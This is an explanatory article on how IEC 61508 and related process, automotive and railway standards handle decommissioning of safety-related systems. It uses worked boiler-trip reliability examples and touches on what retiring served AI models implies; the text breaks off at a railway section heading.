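# Decommissioning under IEC 61508, in aviation and in nuclear power, and what it implies for retiring AI models

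## What is a safety-related system, and what does it mean to retire one?

Decommissioning means taking a system or plant permanently out of service in a controlled way. Industries with dangerous equipment treat it as a stage with its own duties. A machine can injure people while workers shut it down or take it apart, and the devices that guard it can wear out or become outdated, often while the machine still has years of use left. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general international standard for electronic protective devices, IEC 61508. The current text, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), divides a system's life into sixteen phases, the last of which is decommissioning.

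Aviation and nuclear power have their own rules for retiring an aircraft type or a reactor. Companies that offer AI models over a network now withdraw models too, and it is an open question how far the older industries' duties apply to these companies.

### A boiler and its high-pressure trip

A factory might have a boiler that burns gas to make steam. An electronic controller reads the steam pressure and adjusts the gas supply to hold it near 10 bar. If the controller fails with the gas fully on, the pressure climbs and the boiler may burst. The factory has therefore fitted a second device, which engineers call a high-pressure trip, with its own pressure sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve in the gas line. When the pressure reaches 12 bar, the trip closes the valve and the fire goes out.

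The boiler is the *equipment under control* (EUC), meaning the machine, plant or process that can cause harm and that the protective system guards. Part 4 of the standard (IEC, 2010) defines the EUC separately from the EUC control system, which here is the controller that holds the pressure at 10 bar. Drawing the EUC's boundary takes some judgment. In *Functional Safety*, a compendium for engineering students in Norway, Lundteigen (2026) warns against defining the EUC too narrowly, because the analysis can then miss interactions between parts of the equipment. A boundary around the boiler's steel shell alone would leave out the gas line, and therefore the chance of a leak into the boiler house.

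The *safety function* is the protective action, in this case closing the gas valve when the pressure reaches 12 bar. The *safety-related system* is everything that has to work for that action to happen. In its basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) counts the whole chain from sensor through logic to final actuator, "including any critical actions of a human operator". If the factory relied on an attendant to hear an alarm and turn a hand valve, the attendant's action would be part of the system.

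*Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on a safety-related system acting correctly when needed. Thick steel also protects against bursting, but it does not act on anything, so it is not part of functional safety. A spring-loaded relief valve does act, letting steam escape at 13 bar, but it has no electronics. It still contributes to functional safety under IEC's 2010 definition, which includes "other risk reduction measures" beside the electronic systems. Lundteigen finds the official boundary vague and prefers her own narrower definition, limited to active systems that involve electrical or electronic technology.

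The two IEC texts also differ on whether a system must be assigned a protective role to count as safety-related. The 2004 guide counts any system that carries out safety functions, whatever its technology. The 2010 definition requires a "designated system", one to which somebody has assigned the protective role. The trip meets both definitions, since the factory bought it for that purpose. But if the 2010 wording is read strictly, a tool that staff gradually come to depend on without anyone assigning it a protective role would fall outside the standard, and its owner would have no obligations under IEC 61508 when withdrawing it.

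### How reliable the trip has to be

A specification for the trip states what the trip must do and how reliably it must do it. The hazard analysis determines the action (which valve, at what pressure, how fast), and the risk assessment determines the required reliability. For a function that is needed no more than once a year on average, reliability is measured by the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average chance that the function fails when it is needed.

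Suppose the controller lets the pressure run away once every two years, and the owner will accept an overpressure that nothing stops once in 400 years at most. The trip then has to make such events 200 times rarer, which fixes its PFD:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × PFD

0.0025 = 0.5 × 0.005

A PFD of 0.005 allows one failure in 200 demands. Its reciprocal, 200, is the risk reduction factor. The standard sorts PFD values into four bands, called *safety integrity levels* (SIL), and this trip needs SIL 2.

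| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |

The trip can be less reliable if the owner counts the relief valve. Suppose that valve sticks once in ten demands, independently of the trip. The trip then has to reduce the risk by a factor of only 20, which means a PFD of 0.05 and SIL 1. If someone later removes the relief valve, unstopped overpressures become ten times as frequent, even though the trip works as well as when it was installed. The SIL required of the trip therefore depends on what other protection the owner assumes the boiler has.

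The SIL also applies to a safety function rather than to the equipment that performs it. One logic unit may carry out several functions with different SILs, and the strictest SIL then governs the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent of one another. Lundteigen explains that SILs are useful alongside PFD because a PFD calculation omits some kinds of failure, relies on uncertain data, and gives engineers little guidance on how to write software or organise their work. The SIL sets how strict the requirements for software and work organisation are. These requirements matter because engineers generally can't estimate the probability of a design mistake.

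IEC does not accept a claimed probability of failure below 0.00001 for a single system in this mode. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling has many SIL 4 functions. The standard does not cover a single electronic system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less than SIL 1. Functions that plants call on more often, or that work continuously, are measured by dangerous failures per hour.

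### The sixteen phases

The *safety lifecycle* is the standard's ordered list of phases from first idea to disposal. In phases 1 to 5, the boiler's owner describes the plant, settles the scope, analyses hazards and risks, writes the overall safety requirements and allocates them among the trip, the relief valve and any other measures. Phases 6 to 8 cover planning for operation and maintenance, validation, and installation. The diagram shows no separate planning phase for decommissioning at this point. Phases 9 and 10 cover specifying and building the trip, and phase 11 covers the other measures. Fitters install everything in phase 12, and in phase 13 the owner confirms on site that the parts work together.

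In phase 14, operation and maintenance, technicians test the trip at intervals, record its failures and recalculate its PFD from the results. While the trip is being repaired, the factory needs another arrangement, perhaps an attendant at the gauge. In phase 15, modification and retrofit, an engineer who wants to raise the trip pressure or replace the logic unit follows the diagram back to whichever earlier phase the change affects and works forward from there. Phase 16 is decommissioning, which Part 1 of the standard covers in a clause of about one page titled "Decommissioning or disposal".

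Lundteigen says operation and modification last 10 to 30 years, sometimes more. Her compendium has a section on following up the system during those two phases but none on the sixteenth phase, decommissioning. That is only one teacher's choice, but the standard's own clause on decommissioning is also short.

The border between phase 15 (modification) and phase 16 (decommissioning) is not always clear. If the factory replaces an old trip while the boiler stays in use, the old trip has reached the end of its life, but for the boiler the replacement is a modification. The trip and the boiler reach the end of their lives together only if the factory retires both at once.

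### From relays to a family of standards

Before the 1980s, protective logic consisted of simple electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers doubted that they should be used for protection. Software was harder to verify than wiring, its faults could stay hidden until an unusual condition triggered them, and people could easily introduce new faults when they changed it. The IEC and industry responded with a common standard, IEC 61508. The first edition dates from 1998, although IEC's introductory technical report (2005) lists three of its seven parts as dated 2000. The second edition replaced it in April 2010, and a third should follow in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

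From the start, manufacturers could apply IEC 61508 directly to their products, and committees could base standards for particular industries on it. Its first four parts are "basic safety publications", so IEC committees must use them, wherever applicable, when writing standards for their own fields. A requirement carries over only if the sector committee includes it or refers to it. Sector standards use the industry's own vocabulary, may simplify requirements, and usually leave the detailed design of components to IEC 61508. So in the process industry, the maker of the boiler's logic unit would certify it to IEC 61508, while a chemical company that assembles a protective system from certified parts would work to IEC 61511.

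The machinery standard is IEC 62061, and *Safety of machinery* places it "within the framework of IEC 61508" in its scope clause. Nuclear power has IEC 61513, which IEC (2026) has just reissued in a third edition. Cars have ISO 26262, and European railways have a group of three standards. Aviation is different because its software standard, DO-178B, appeared in 1992, six years before IEC 61508, and so cannot be based on it.

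None of these texts is binding by itself. The IEC describes its publications as recommendations, which become obligatory only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires compliance.

### Four things that people call retirement

In ordinary speech, "retiring" the boiler or its trip can mean switching it off, dismantling it, ending support for it or destroying it. Each can happen without the others.

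Switching a system off stops its function. The factory may shut the boiler down for good but leave it connected to the gas main, with the maker still ready to repair it. Once the gas is off and the pressure has fallen, the boiler stays without further help in what the standard calls a *safe state*, the state of the equipment under control when safety is achieved. According to a note in Part 4, a safe state in some situations lasts only as long as something continuously controls the equipment, so the owner cannot simply switch everything off. If the factory instead switches off the trip while the boiler is burning, unstopped overpressures rise from one every 400 years to one every two years in the first calculation above, which ignores the relief valve.

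Dismantling means taking equipment apart or removing it from its place, and it need not end the safety function. Suppose the trip has two channels, each able to close the gas valve alone. A fitter can unbolt one and send it to another factory, where it may work for another ten years. The boiler keeps its safety function but has less redundancy. Nobody has destroyed either channel, and the maker still supports both.

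When the maker ends support, it stops supplying spare parts, repairs and software corrections. This affects the boiler only later, in phase 14, when a unit fails its test and no replacement exists, or when someone finds a fault in the program that nobody will correct. The PFD on file may also assume prompt repair, in which case it slowly becomes wrong even though the trip looks the same.

Destroying a thing puts it beyond recovery. The boiler is destroyed when it is scrapped, but information can be destroyed even if the hardware remains. If the maker erases the last copy of the trip's source program, every trip already in use keeps working, the boilers keep running, and spare parts can remain on sale. The loss becomes apparent when someone needs to correct the program or wants to examine it after an accident.

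### Served AI models

A *served model* is an AI model that runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers and that customers use over a network. Customers never hold the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model and without which it cannot run. The provider therefore decides when a served model stops running, whereas a model whose weights have been published for download can go on running wherever someone has kept a copy. *Deprecation* is the provider's announcement that it will withdraw the model, usually on a stated date, and until then the model normally answers as before. *Retirement* is the point at which the model stops being generally available. It is closest to switching off, and software that still calls the model will generally get an error, but the provider may keep the weights, use the model internally, or bring it back. *Deletion* of the last copy of the weights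 is destruction, because the provider could train a similar model but should not expect to get the same one back. A provider can retire a model without ever deleting it, and could also delete its archive copy of a model that is still running.

A served model can have a part in keeping equipment like the boiler safe. The 2004 guide lists "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety" among its examples of safety-related systems. If the factory's attendant uses a served model to interpret alarms, and the factory relies on that interpretation to keep the boiler safe, the model may be part of the chain between sensor and valve. The provider then decides how long the model stays available, but doesn't control the boiler and probably doesn't know it exists.

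## What does IEC 61508 require before a safety-related system is withdrawn?

An owner who wants to scrap a boiler together with its high-pressure trip must follow clause 7.17 of Part 1, "Decommissioning or disposal". The clause requires the owner to study how the removal will affect safety, make permission depend on the results, and plan and record the work. It consists of a one-sentence objective and seven numbered requirements. An owner who removes the trip but keeps the boiler running must instead follow clause 7.16, "Overall modification and retrofit", which is similar.

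The requirements described here come from the final draft of the first edition, which IEC produced in 1997 and which is openly available. IEC sells the current edition, published in 2010. Public previews show that the published first edition (IEC, 1998) and the 2010 edition keep both clauses under the same numbers and titles, along with the table on assessors' independence and the model list of documents. The wording under those headings may differ, so an owner who has to comply needs the 2010 text. IEC also sells a version of it that marks the changes since 1998.

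### The seven requirements in order

Under IEC 61508, functional safety should be "appropriate for the circumstances" both while the owner decommissions or disposes of the equipment under control and afterwards. Protection can therefore be reduced as the danger falls. For example, a cold, empty boiler with no gas supply needs no high-pressure trip. The objective still applies after the boiler is gone because the machines that stood beside it may still be running.

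IEC's 1997 draft requires the owner to complete an *impact analysis* before any decommissioning activity, even disconnecting a pressure gauge. This is a documented study of how a change or removal would affect safety. It covers every safety-related system associated with the boiler, as well as adjacent equipment and the systems that protect it. The clause does not define "adjacent". Distance is a poor guide, because the danger comes from what two machines share, such as a gas pipe, a power supply or a logic unit. If one logic unit runs the trips of two boilers, removing it with the first boiler leaves the second unprotected.

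The impact analysis must include a hazard and risk analysis detailed enough to show which lifecycle phases the owner has to repeat and how thoroughly. A page may be enough for a standalone boiler that shares nothing with other equipment. Since the 2010 edition, the hazard and risk analysis must also consider malevolent and unauthorised actions across all relevant lifecycle phases, which the 1997 scope did not include. During a removal, this could mean considering who can reach a half-dismantled gas line at night. Under a separate requirement, the owner must then document the results.

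Decommissioning may begin only after someone issues an authorised request under the company's procedures for managing functional safety, and the authorisation must depend on the results of the impact analysis. The analysis therefore has to be done before phase 16 formally starts, even though the standard places it in that phase. A works manager who sells the boiler for scrap and agrees a collection date before ordering the analysis has done it too late, because the results can no longer change the decision. The clause does not specify which results should lead to a refusal.

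The standard then requires a plan with procedures for closing down the safety-related systems and for dismantling them. The clause implies a sequence without specifying one, because its objective is safety "during" the work. The trip therefore has to stay live until the gas is off, the line is blanked and the steam pressure has fallen.

If any part of the removal affects the functional safety of any safety-related system, the owner must return to the appropriate earlier phase of the lifecycle. The owner then works through all the later phases with the rigour required for the relevant SIL. According to a note, a full hazard and risk analysis may be necessary and may result in a different SIL from the current one.

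According to another note, the functional safety requirements during decommissioning may differ from those in operation. While the boiler is running, the main danger is overpressure, but once fitters start cutting into the gas pipe, it is a leak. A gas detector that mattered little during operation may then become the most important protection in the building. The required SIL can therefore fall for one function while rising for another.

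Finally, the owner keeps a chronological record of the work, with references to the plan and to the impact analysis.

### Two boilers on one gas header

The numbers in this example are invented. Boilers A and B draw their gas from one header, a wide pipe that feeds several burners. The factory wants to scrap A and keep B. B's trip has a PFD of 0.004, something pushes B's pressure up to the trip point 0.1 times a year (once in ten years), and the owner tolerates at most 0.0005 unstopped overpressures a year. With both boilers in service, B passes:

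0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0004 a year

A pressure regulator upstream, sized for two boilers, holds the header steady while both are burning. With A gone, the regulator has to work at half its usual flow, almost closed, where small movements of its valve cause large swings in pressure. Some of these surges push extra gas into B's burner faster than B's controller can respond. Demands on B's trip rise to 0.6 a year:

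0.6 × 0.004 = 0.0024 a year

This is almost five times the limit, although B and its trip are unchanged. To meet the limit with six times as many demands, the trip would need a PFD of about 0.0008 (0.0005 ÷ 0.6), which is in the SIL 3 band. Before the removal, a PFD of 0.005, well inside the SIL 2 band, would have been enough.

The work may be more hazardous than the state it leaves behind. Suppose fitters have to close and reopen sections of the header while they disconnect A, and during those weeks demands on B's trip occur at a rate of one a year.

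| Stage | Demands on B's trip per year | Unstopped overpressures per year | Compared with the limit of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in service | 0.1 | 0.0004 | within it |
| Fitters disconnecting A, B running | 1 | 0.004 | 8 times |
| A gone | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 4.8 times |

During the weeks of the work, the owner can shut B down, which reduces the demands to zero. For the years afterwards, the owner can keep A, fit B with a SIL 3 trip, or fit a smaller regulator that brings demands below 0.125 a year. Another option is a relief valve on B that works independently of the trip and sticks once in ten demands, which lowers the combined figure to 0.00024.

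If the owner scraps boiler A and chooses the SIL 3 trip for boiler B, the return rule requires repeating most of B's safety lifecycle, from the hazard and risk analysis in phase 3 through validation on site. Clause 7.17 requires adequate safety during and after the removal, so B's new trip should be working before the owner removes A, unless B stays shut down in the meantime.

The least certain number is the 0.6 demands a year, because it describes a plant that does not exist yet. B's operating log may help, since clause 7.15, on operation and maintenance, requires the owner to record the time and cause of every demand on the trip. Suppose the log contains one demand in ten years, the source of the 0.1 figure, and that this demand came while A was shut down for an overhaul. If A's overhauls add up to twenty months, the rate with A off is about 0.6 demands a year. One event is weak evidence,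 but it comes from the same pipes and regulator. If the estimate had been above one demand a year, the owner would have had to restate B's requirement in dangerous failures per hour.

### When the trip goes and the boiler stays

The objective of clause 7.17 refers to decommissioning the equipment under control, so removing a safety trip from a boiler that keeps running fits better under clause 7.16. The drafting is not entirely consistent, because the framework diagram in IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition refers to decommissioning the safety-related systems.

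Clause 7.16 has the same main requirements, though the details differ. The owner needs an authorised request and an impact analysis, and permission depends on the analysis. If there is any effect on functional safety, the owner must return to an earlier phase.

| | Modification (7.16) | Decommissioning (7.17) |
|---|---|---|
| What the request contains | hazards that the change may affect, the proposed change, the reasons | no list |
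| What the impact analysis adds | other modifications under way at the same time | adjacent equipment and its protective systems |
| What the owner prepares | procedures, before any modification activity | a plan for closing down and dismantling |
| What the log refers to | the request, the impact analysis, repeated verification and validation, all affected documents | the plan and the impact analysis |

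IEC 61508 requires more paperwork for a modification than for decommissioning. An engineer who wants to raise a boiler's trip pressure from 12 to 12.5 bar must state why, but a manager who wants to scrap the whole boiler need not, unless the company's own procedures require it. The IEC lists typical reasons for a modification, such as repeated faults, new legislation, changes to the equipment and poor performance in operation. Several of these could equally be reasons to remove a system.

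An analyst following either clause can miss the combined effect of changes made at the same time. Suppose that removing a third boiler, C, would raise demands on B's trip from 0.1 to 0.12 a year, and that fitting a new burner on B would do the same. Each change alone gives 0.00048 unstopped overpressures a year, just inside B's limit. If the increases add up, both changes together give 0.14 demands and 0.00056 unstopped overpressures a year, which exceeds the limit. The analyst for the burner has to consider other modifications and retrofits under way, but the removal of C is neither. The analyst for C has to consider adjacent equipment, but clause 7.17 doesn't mention projects in progress on that equipment. Both clauses cover the effect on "any" safety-related system, so a careful analyst would catch the combination in either study, but one who read the specific instructions literally might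 miss it.

Under clause 7.16, the owner also must not assume that test procedures from the original commissioning still work on a running plant. Raising the steam pressure to the trip point was a harmless test in an empty boiler house before start-up, but technicians may need a different test for B's new trip, because staff now work nearby and production depends on B.

### Who judges the removal, and what goes on file

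The people who write the impact analysis may belong to the team that wants to remove the boiler. As a check on their work, clause 8 requires a *functional safety assessment*, in which one or more appointed people judge whether the safety-related systems achieve functional safety. The assessment covers every lifecycle phase, including decommissioning. The assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment, and they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

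For phases 12 to 16, how independent the assessors should be depends on the harm that would result if the safety-related system failed when needed. For the design of the electronic systems, it depends on the SIL. The minimum levels in the 1997 draft are as follows.

| Consequence of failure | Usual minimum | Minimum where the design is unfamiliar, novel or complex |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | independent person | independent person |
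| Serious permanent injury, or one death | independent person | independent department |
| Several deaths | independent department | independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | independent organisation | independent organisation |

If boiler B could burst and kill one attendant, an independent person can assess the removal of A, provided the design is familiar. If B stands beside a canteen, at least a separate department must do the assessment. A small company may have to hire outsiders to get enough independence. In a large company, an internal safety organisation may qualify if it has its own management and budget. These levels are "highly recommended" rather than absolute, so an owner may use a less independent assessor but should record the reasons.

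Assessments may follow each phase or several phases, as long as one takes place before the hazards are present. For a new plant the deadline is start-up, but for a removal it is less clear, because the plant's hazards have been present for years. The sensible reading is that the assessors should finish before the removal creates new hazards, which in the example means before fitters first close a section of the header, but clause 8 does not say this explicitly.

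Clause 7.18 also requires *verification*, a check that the outputs of each phase meet that phase's objectives and requirements. For phase 16, this means showing that safety was adequate during the work and stays adequate afterwards. Someone should therefore check B's demand log some time after A is withdrawn to see whether 0.6 was a fair estimate.

Annex A of Part 1 contains a model set of documents. It is advisory, and it lists three for decommissioning:

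- An impact analysis *report* describes the results of the study. For boiler A it would contain the figure of 0.0024, the way the analyst arrived at 0.6 demands a year, and the remedy chosen for B.
- A decommissioning *plan* states when, how and by whom each activity happens, including the moment at which A's trip may go off.
- A decommissioning *log* records events in order of time, such as the date on which a fitter blanked A's gas line and the name of the person who checked it.

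The annex's model list of documents includes a request, an impact analysis report and a log for modification. For decommissioning it lists only the report and the log, although clause 7.17 also requires a request. An owner who copies the list without reading the clause could end up with no record of who gave permission. Each document may run from a few lines to many pages, and for a small, simple system they can all be kept in one tabbed binder. Because the information matters more than its format, it can also be kept in a database.

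### The third edition

The third edition is close but not yet in force. IEC circulated a committee draft for a vote that ran from February to May 2025, and the vote on the final text closed on 13 November 2026. Two days later, the public project records still listed Part 1 and Part 4 (definitions) as in development, at the stage after the vote (code 50.60). A search on 4 December 2026 found no published edition, which fits The 61508 Association's forecast of early 2027. Until publication, owners work to the 2010 text.

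Clause 7.17 keeps its number and title in the 2025 draft, and the official list of significant changes to Part 1 includes nothing on decommissioning. The revision will affect owners mainly through the activities around the clause. The 2025 draft replaces the tables of assessors' independence with a binding Annex B, which sets minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, and audit and assessment. The minimum for verification is new; a note in the 1997 draft left the degree of independence to project circumstances and industry standards. If the final text follows the 2025 draft, the person who checks the removal of boiler A against its objectives will also have to meet a minimum level. Part 4 adds definitions of three levels of independence for people, IL1 to IL3. IEC's summary of the final text also mentions more detailed requirements on competence.

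The hazard and risk analysis includes human factors. These could matter in a removal if people have come to rely on the equipment in ways its designers never intended. For instance, an attendant might treat an alarm on boiler A as an early warning of trouble on boiler B.

The scope of the 2025 draft also addresses artificial intelligence, which the 2010 scope does not mention. It sorts the relevant software into three "software technology classes". The standard would apply on its own to class I software. For class II software, it would apply together with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification on functional safety and AI. The draft excludes class III software from its scope, though a note allows owners to apply SILs to the hardware that runs it.

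The definitions are in Part 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the draft cites, uses a similar scheme. Broadly, engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods for class III. On that reading, a large language model would probably fall into class III today, since engineers have no accepted way to show that its failure rate stays below a given limit.

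According to IEC's summary, the scope of the final text clarifies the position of AI by software technology class. The text limits requirements on AI, human factors and security to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance. An owner who removes a protective system containing AI will therefore follow the same clause 7.17 as any other owner, with no separate duties for the AI component.

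### The limits of the clause

Clause 7.17 lists what the owner has to analyse but gives no method for doing it. This is the standard's general approach. IEC notes in the 2010 introduction that the standard offers a framework and example techniques but does not mandate a method for determining a SIL. In the two-boiler example, the decision depends on the estimate of 0.6 demands a year. An analyst who put it at 0.12 would find 0.00048 unstopped overpressures a year and approve the removal with no change to B. The clause does not specify which estimate to use when the evidence is thin, or require a safety margin for the uncertainty. The argument for leaving the method open is that the same clause has to cover boilers, presses and railway signals, and a method that suited one would fit the others badly. Committees for particular industries can add detail, as the process industry has done in clause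 18 of IEC 61511.

Part 1 also excludes from its scope hazards that arise from the electronic equipment itself, such as electric shock. A fitter dismantling the trip faces that hazard when working inside its cabinet. The owner has to deal with it under ordinary workplace safety rules, alongside the impact analysis. Removals have caused accidents in several ways, and an impact analysis on protective systems would not have covered all of them.

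The duties begin only when the owner plans decommissioning or disposal. If the owner turns off boiler A but leaves it connected to the header, clause 7.17 arguably does not apply, although the owner must still maintain A's protective systems under clause 7.15. Clause 7.17 does not address cost, so the owner need not set money aside for the work or show that enough is available. A company in financial trouble has a reason to leave the boiler standing, and nothing in the clause discourages it from doing so. The removal also needs no outside permission, because the authorised request comes from the company's own procedures.

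The standard also leaves a gap in long-term record keeping. The owner must keep a chronological record, but the clause doesn't set how long to keep it or name anyone to look after it if the company closes. The general documentation rules don't fill this gap. They require enough information at each phase for the phases and verification that follow. Decommissioning is the last phase, so once someone has verified the removal, that rule gives little reason to keep the file. Each party need hold only the information for its own activities, so the boiler's owner, the trip's maker and the dismantling contractor may each have only part of the history. The documents must be accessible and maintainable, but the standard doesn't specify for how long. Fifteen years later, an engineer may find no explanation of why boiler B has a SIL 3 trip and may remove it as unnecessary.

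The clause also does not protect people who depend on what the equipment produces. Suppose the factory sells surplus steam from boiler A to a laundry next door. If the laundry's machines count as adjacent equipment with protective systems, the impact analysis has to cover only the effect on those systems. The clause does not require the owner to give the laundry notice, help it find another supply or ask what it uses the steam for. Any protection the laundry has comes from its supply contract or from other law.

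## How do the process, car and railway standards treat removal?

Some industry standards add more to clause 7.17 of IEC 61508 than others. The process industry standard has a clause on removing protective systems, which applies even to the removal of a single safety function. The car standard assigns the planning to the manufacturer, many years before the car is scrapped. The railway standard makes decommissioning the last of twelve phases and addresses both the companies that run railways and their suppliers.

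### Clause 18 of IEC 61511, step by step

IEC 61511 applies to chemical works, refineries and oil platforms. Engineers there call a safety-related system a *safety instrumented system* and a safety function a *safety instrumented function*. Clause 18 of Part 1 (2016 edition) covers removal in less than a page and has two objectives. First, the owner must review the removal and get authorisation beforehand. Second, the safety functions that the plant still needs must keep working during the removal. The second objective is more specific than IEC 61508, which requires only functional safety that is appropriate for the circumstances.

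Suppose a chemical company runs a reactor whose contents heat up as they react. One logic unit carries out three safety functions. At high temperature it closes the feed valve and starts an emergency cooling pump, at high pressure it opens a vent, and at high level it closes the same feed valve. The company then changes its recipe so that the reaction gives off almost no heat, and wants to remove the temperature function.

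Before removing even this one function, the company needs procedures for authorising and controlling changes. These must include a clear way to request the work and identify the hazards it may affect. This adds to IEC 61508, which does not list what a decommissioning request must contain. Here the request should mention overfilling as well as overheating, because the level function uses the same feed valve.

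The company then analyses the effect on functional safety. It updates the hazard and risk analysis far enough to show which parts of the safety lifecycle the removal affects, and re-evaluates the phases that follow. The analysis has to cover safety during the work and the effect on adjacent operating units and "facility services", such as cooling water, steam, compressed air and electricity. If the emergency cooling pump also serves as a backup for a distillation column next door, scrapping it leaves the column without that backup. Clause 7.17 mentions adjacent equipment but not shared services.

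The results go into the safety planning, and the company must repeat any verification and validation they show to be necessary. *Validation* means demonstrating on site that the system does what its specification requires. In this example, technicians would test the pressure and level functions again even though nobody meant to change them. Work may start only with proper documentation and authorisation.

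In the process industry, clause 18 covers the removal of "part or all" of a safety system, whether or not the process continues, so it applies when an owner removes a trip but keeps the boiler running.

In other respects IEC 61511 is stricter about modifying a system than about removing one. Before a modification starts, clause 17 requires a completed functional safety assessment, and the owner must keep a record of the reason for the change. Clause 18 repeats neither requirement. Emerson's *SIS 303* (2005), a training course from a supplier of plant automation, treats decommissioning as a special type of modification, so all the modification requirements apply. The course is older than the 2016 edition, but its reading still makes sense, because taking one function out of a running system changes the rest of it.

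Keeping the remaining functions working can be difficult. To disconnect the temperature sensor, fitters may have to put the level function in *bypass*, which means temporarily switching off its effect. Under clause 16, the process may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Each bypass also needs authorisation, a visible indication and a log entry. If the fitters work only by day and the plant runs all night, technicians have to test the system before the later shifts rely on it, according to Emerson.

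### Total and partial decommissioning

In total decommissioning, the plant no longer needs any of the protection, usually because the process has ended. The owner shuts the plant down and removes the safety system. Emerson calls this relatively straightforward because the process hazards end with the process, leaving mainly the danger from leftover chemicals. This is true only when the vessels are empty and no neighbouring unit shares the equipment.

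Partial decommissioning is harder, because fitters have to remove some components and leave others that look much the same. In the reactor example, they can remove the temperature sensor but must leave the feed valve, because the level function uses it. Emerson therefore recommends that the plan refer in detail to the safety requirements specification, which states what each function must do, and identify every paragraph that the removal affects. The plan should also name the people who will supervise, carry out and approve each activity.

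Old offshore platforms may have many functions they no longer need. As an oil or gas field empties, its pressure falls, and a system installed to protect pipes from high pressure may become unnecessary. Singh and Baggaley (2016), in *Implementing Functional Safety on Ageing Installations Offshore*, describe a review that their consultancy, DNV GL, carried out with a North Sea operator. The team checked about 6,000 entries in the platform's hazard and operability studies, in which engineers had asked, pipe by pipe, what would happen if flow or pressure went wrong. About 600 needed closer analysis, and many of those proved to be false alarms. The team ended with 55 safety functions, while the platform's shutdown systems contained about 800.

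This does not mean that the operator could scrap the other 745 or so functions. Singh and Baggaley suggest moving such functions into ordinary control systems or "perhaps" decommissioning them. They also emphasise savings on testing, and their firm sells this kind of review. The result depends on the field's pressure staying low, so the operator has to repeat the analysis if it later connects a new well at higher pressure.

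### Why unused program code has to go

After the temperature sensor is gone, the logic unit still contains the instructions that read it. Clause 18 does not mention program code, but Emerson considers it a common mistake to keep such instructions and make the program skip them in case the company wants them back. It wants engineers to delete or rebuild the unneeded part. Unneeded code, or "dead code", makes the program harder to audit, takes up memory and processor time, and adds places where a fault can occur. Instructions that an engineer has turned into comments normally take no processor time, because the logic unit doesn't run them. But someone can reactivate them by accident, and the accidental reactivation of leftover code contributed to the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

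Emerson also warns against "dummy" inputs, where an engineer replaces a retired sensor's signal with a fixed value so that the surrounding logic need not change. Suppose the pressure function reads three sensors and acts when any two read high. Each sensor misses a high pressure 2% of the time, independently of the others. The function fails if at least two sensors miss:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

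The company retires one sensor, and an engineer fixes its input at "normal". Now both remaining sensors must read high before the vent opens, so one miss is enough to defeat the function:

1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04

The sensors are now over thirty times as likely to miss a high pressure. Considered alone, they have dropped from the SIL 2 band to the SIL 1 band, although a test of each sensor would find no fault. If the engineer rebuilds the logic so that either sensor can open the vent, the probability of missing a high pressure is 0.02², or 0.0004. False alarms become more frequent, however, because one faulty sensor can then open the vent.

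The owner of a plant that will close within a few months may prefer to leave the old code in place, because every edit can introduce a new fault. Clause 16 of IEC 61511 also requires full validation after any change to the program, with a proof test of each function affected, unless a suitable review and partial tests show that the change is correct. These reasons are much weaker for a plant with years to run, because clause 18 already requires re-validation after the removal and later engineers will have to work out what the old code was for. Deletion is easier when each safety function is stored as a separate module. Emerson advertises a product that does this, so it has a commercial interest, but the principle holds for any maker's system.

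### Cars and the dismantler the maker never meets

The car standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic safety systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its Part 7, "Production, operation, service and decommissioning" (ISO, 2018), puts planning for decommissioning in the same clause as planning for production, so in practice the maker has to plan for both before it builds the first car.

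A factory owner can plan a boiler's removal when the time comes, with the boiler's files and staff at hand, but a carmaker no longer owns the car by the time it is scrapped. A dismantler who has never dealt with the maker takes it apart fifteen or twenty years after the sale, after several owners and perhaps in another country. The carmaker's planning is therefore of little use unless it produces instructions that the dismantler can find and follow.

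Airbags and electric car batteries show what such instructions have to cover. An airbag module contains a small explosive charge, which a control unit fires when its sensors detect a crash. If the airbag never fired, the charge is still live when the car reaches the scrapyard. Disconnecting the battery may not make it safe at once, because the control unit usually stores enough energy to fire the airbag if a crash cuts the battery cable. The dismantler needs to know how long to wait, and whether to remove the module or fire it deliberately. An electric car's main battery may hold several hundred volts. Switches inside the pack normally disconnect the cells from the rest of the car, but the cells themselves stay live, so the dismantler needs to know how to isolate the pack and where not to cut.

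ISO 26262 covers only part of this danger. It excludes electric shock, fire, release of energy and similar hazards unless a malfunction of the electronic systems directly causes them. A shock is within scope if the battery's switches fail to open and leave the cables live, but the shock and fire from sawing into a working battery pack are not. Similarly, the standard covers an airbag that fires because its control unit misreads a severed wire, but not one that goes off in a furnace. A dismantler needs protection in all four cases, so a maker that wrote its instructions from ISO 26262 alone would leave out some of the worst hazards.

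The instructions also have to remain available after the car is taken apart. Dismantlers sell parts, and a battery pack may be reused to store solar power in somebody's garage, without the car's handbook. A label on the pack would reach the new owner, but a document on the carmaker's website might not.

The 2018 edition exempts systems that makers had already released or were developing when it appeared. Many cars that dismantlers handle today are older than that edition. A revision of Part 7 has been under way since October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

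### Railways and the two parties who act

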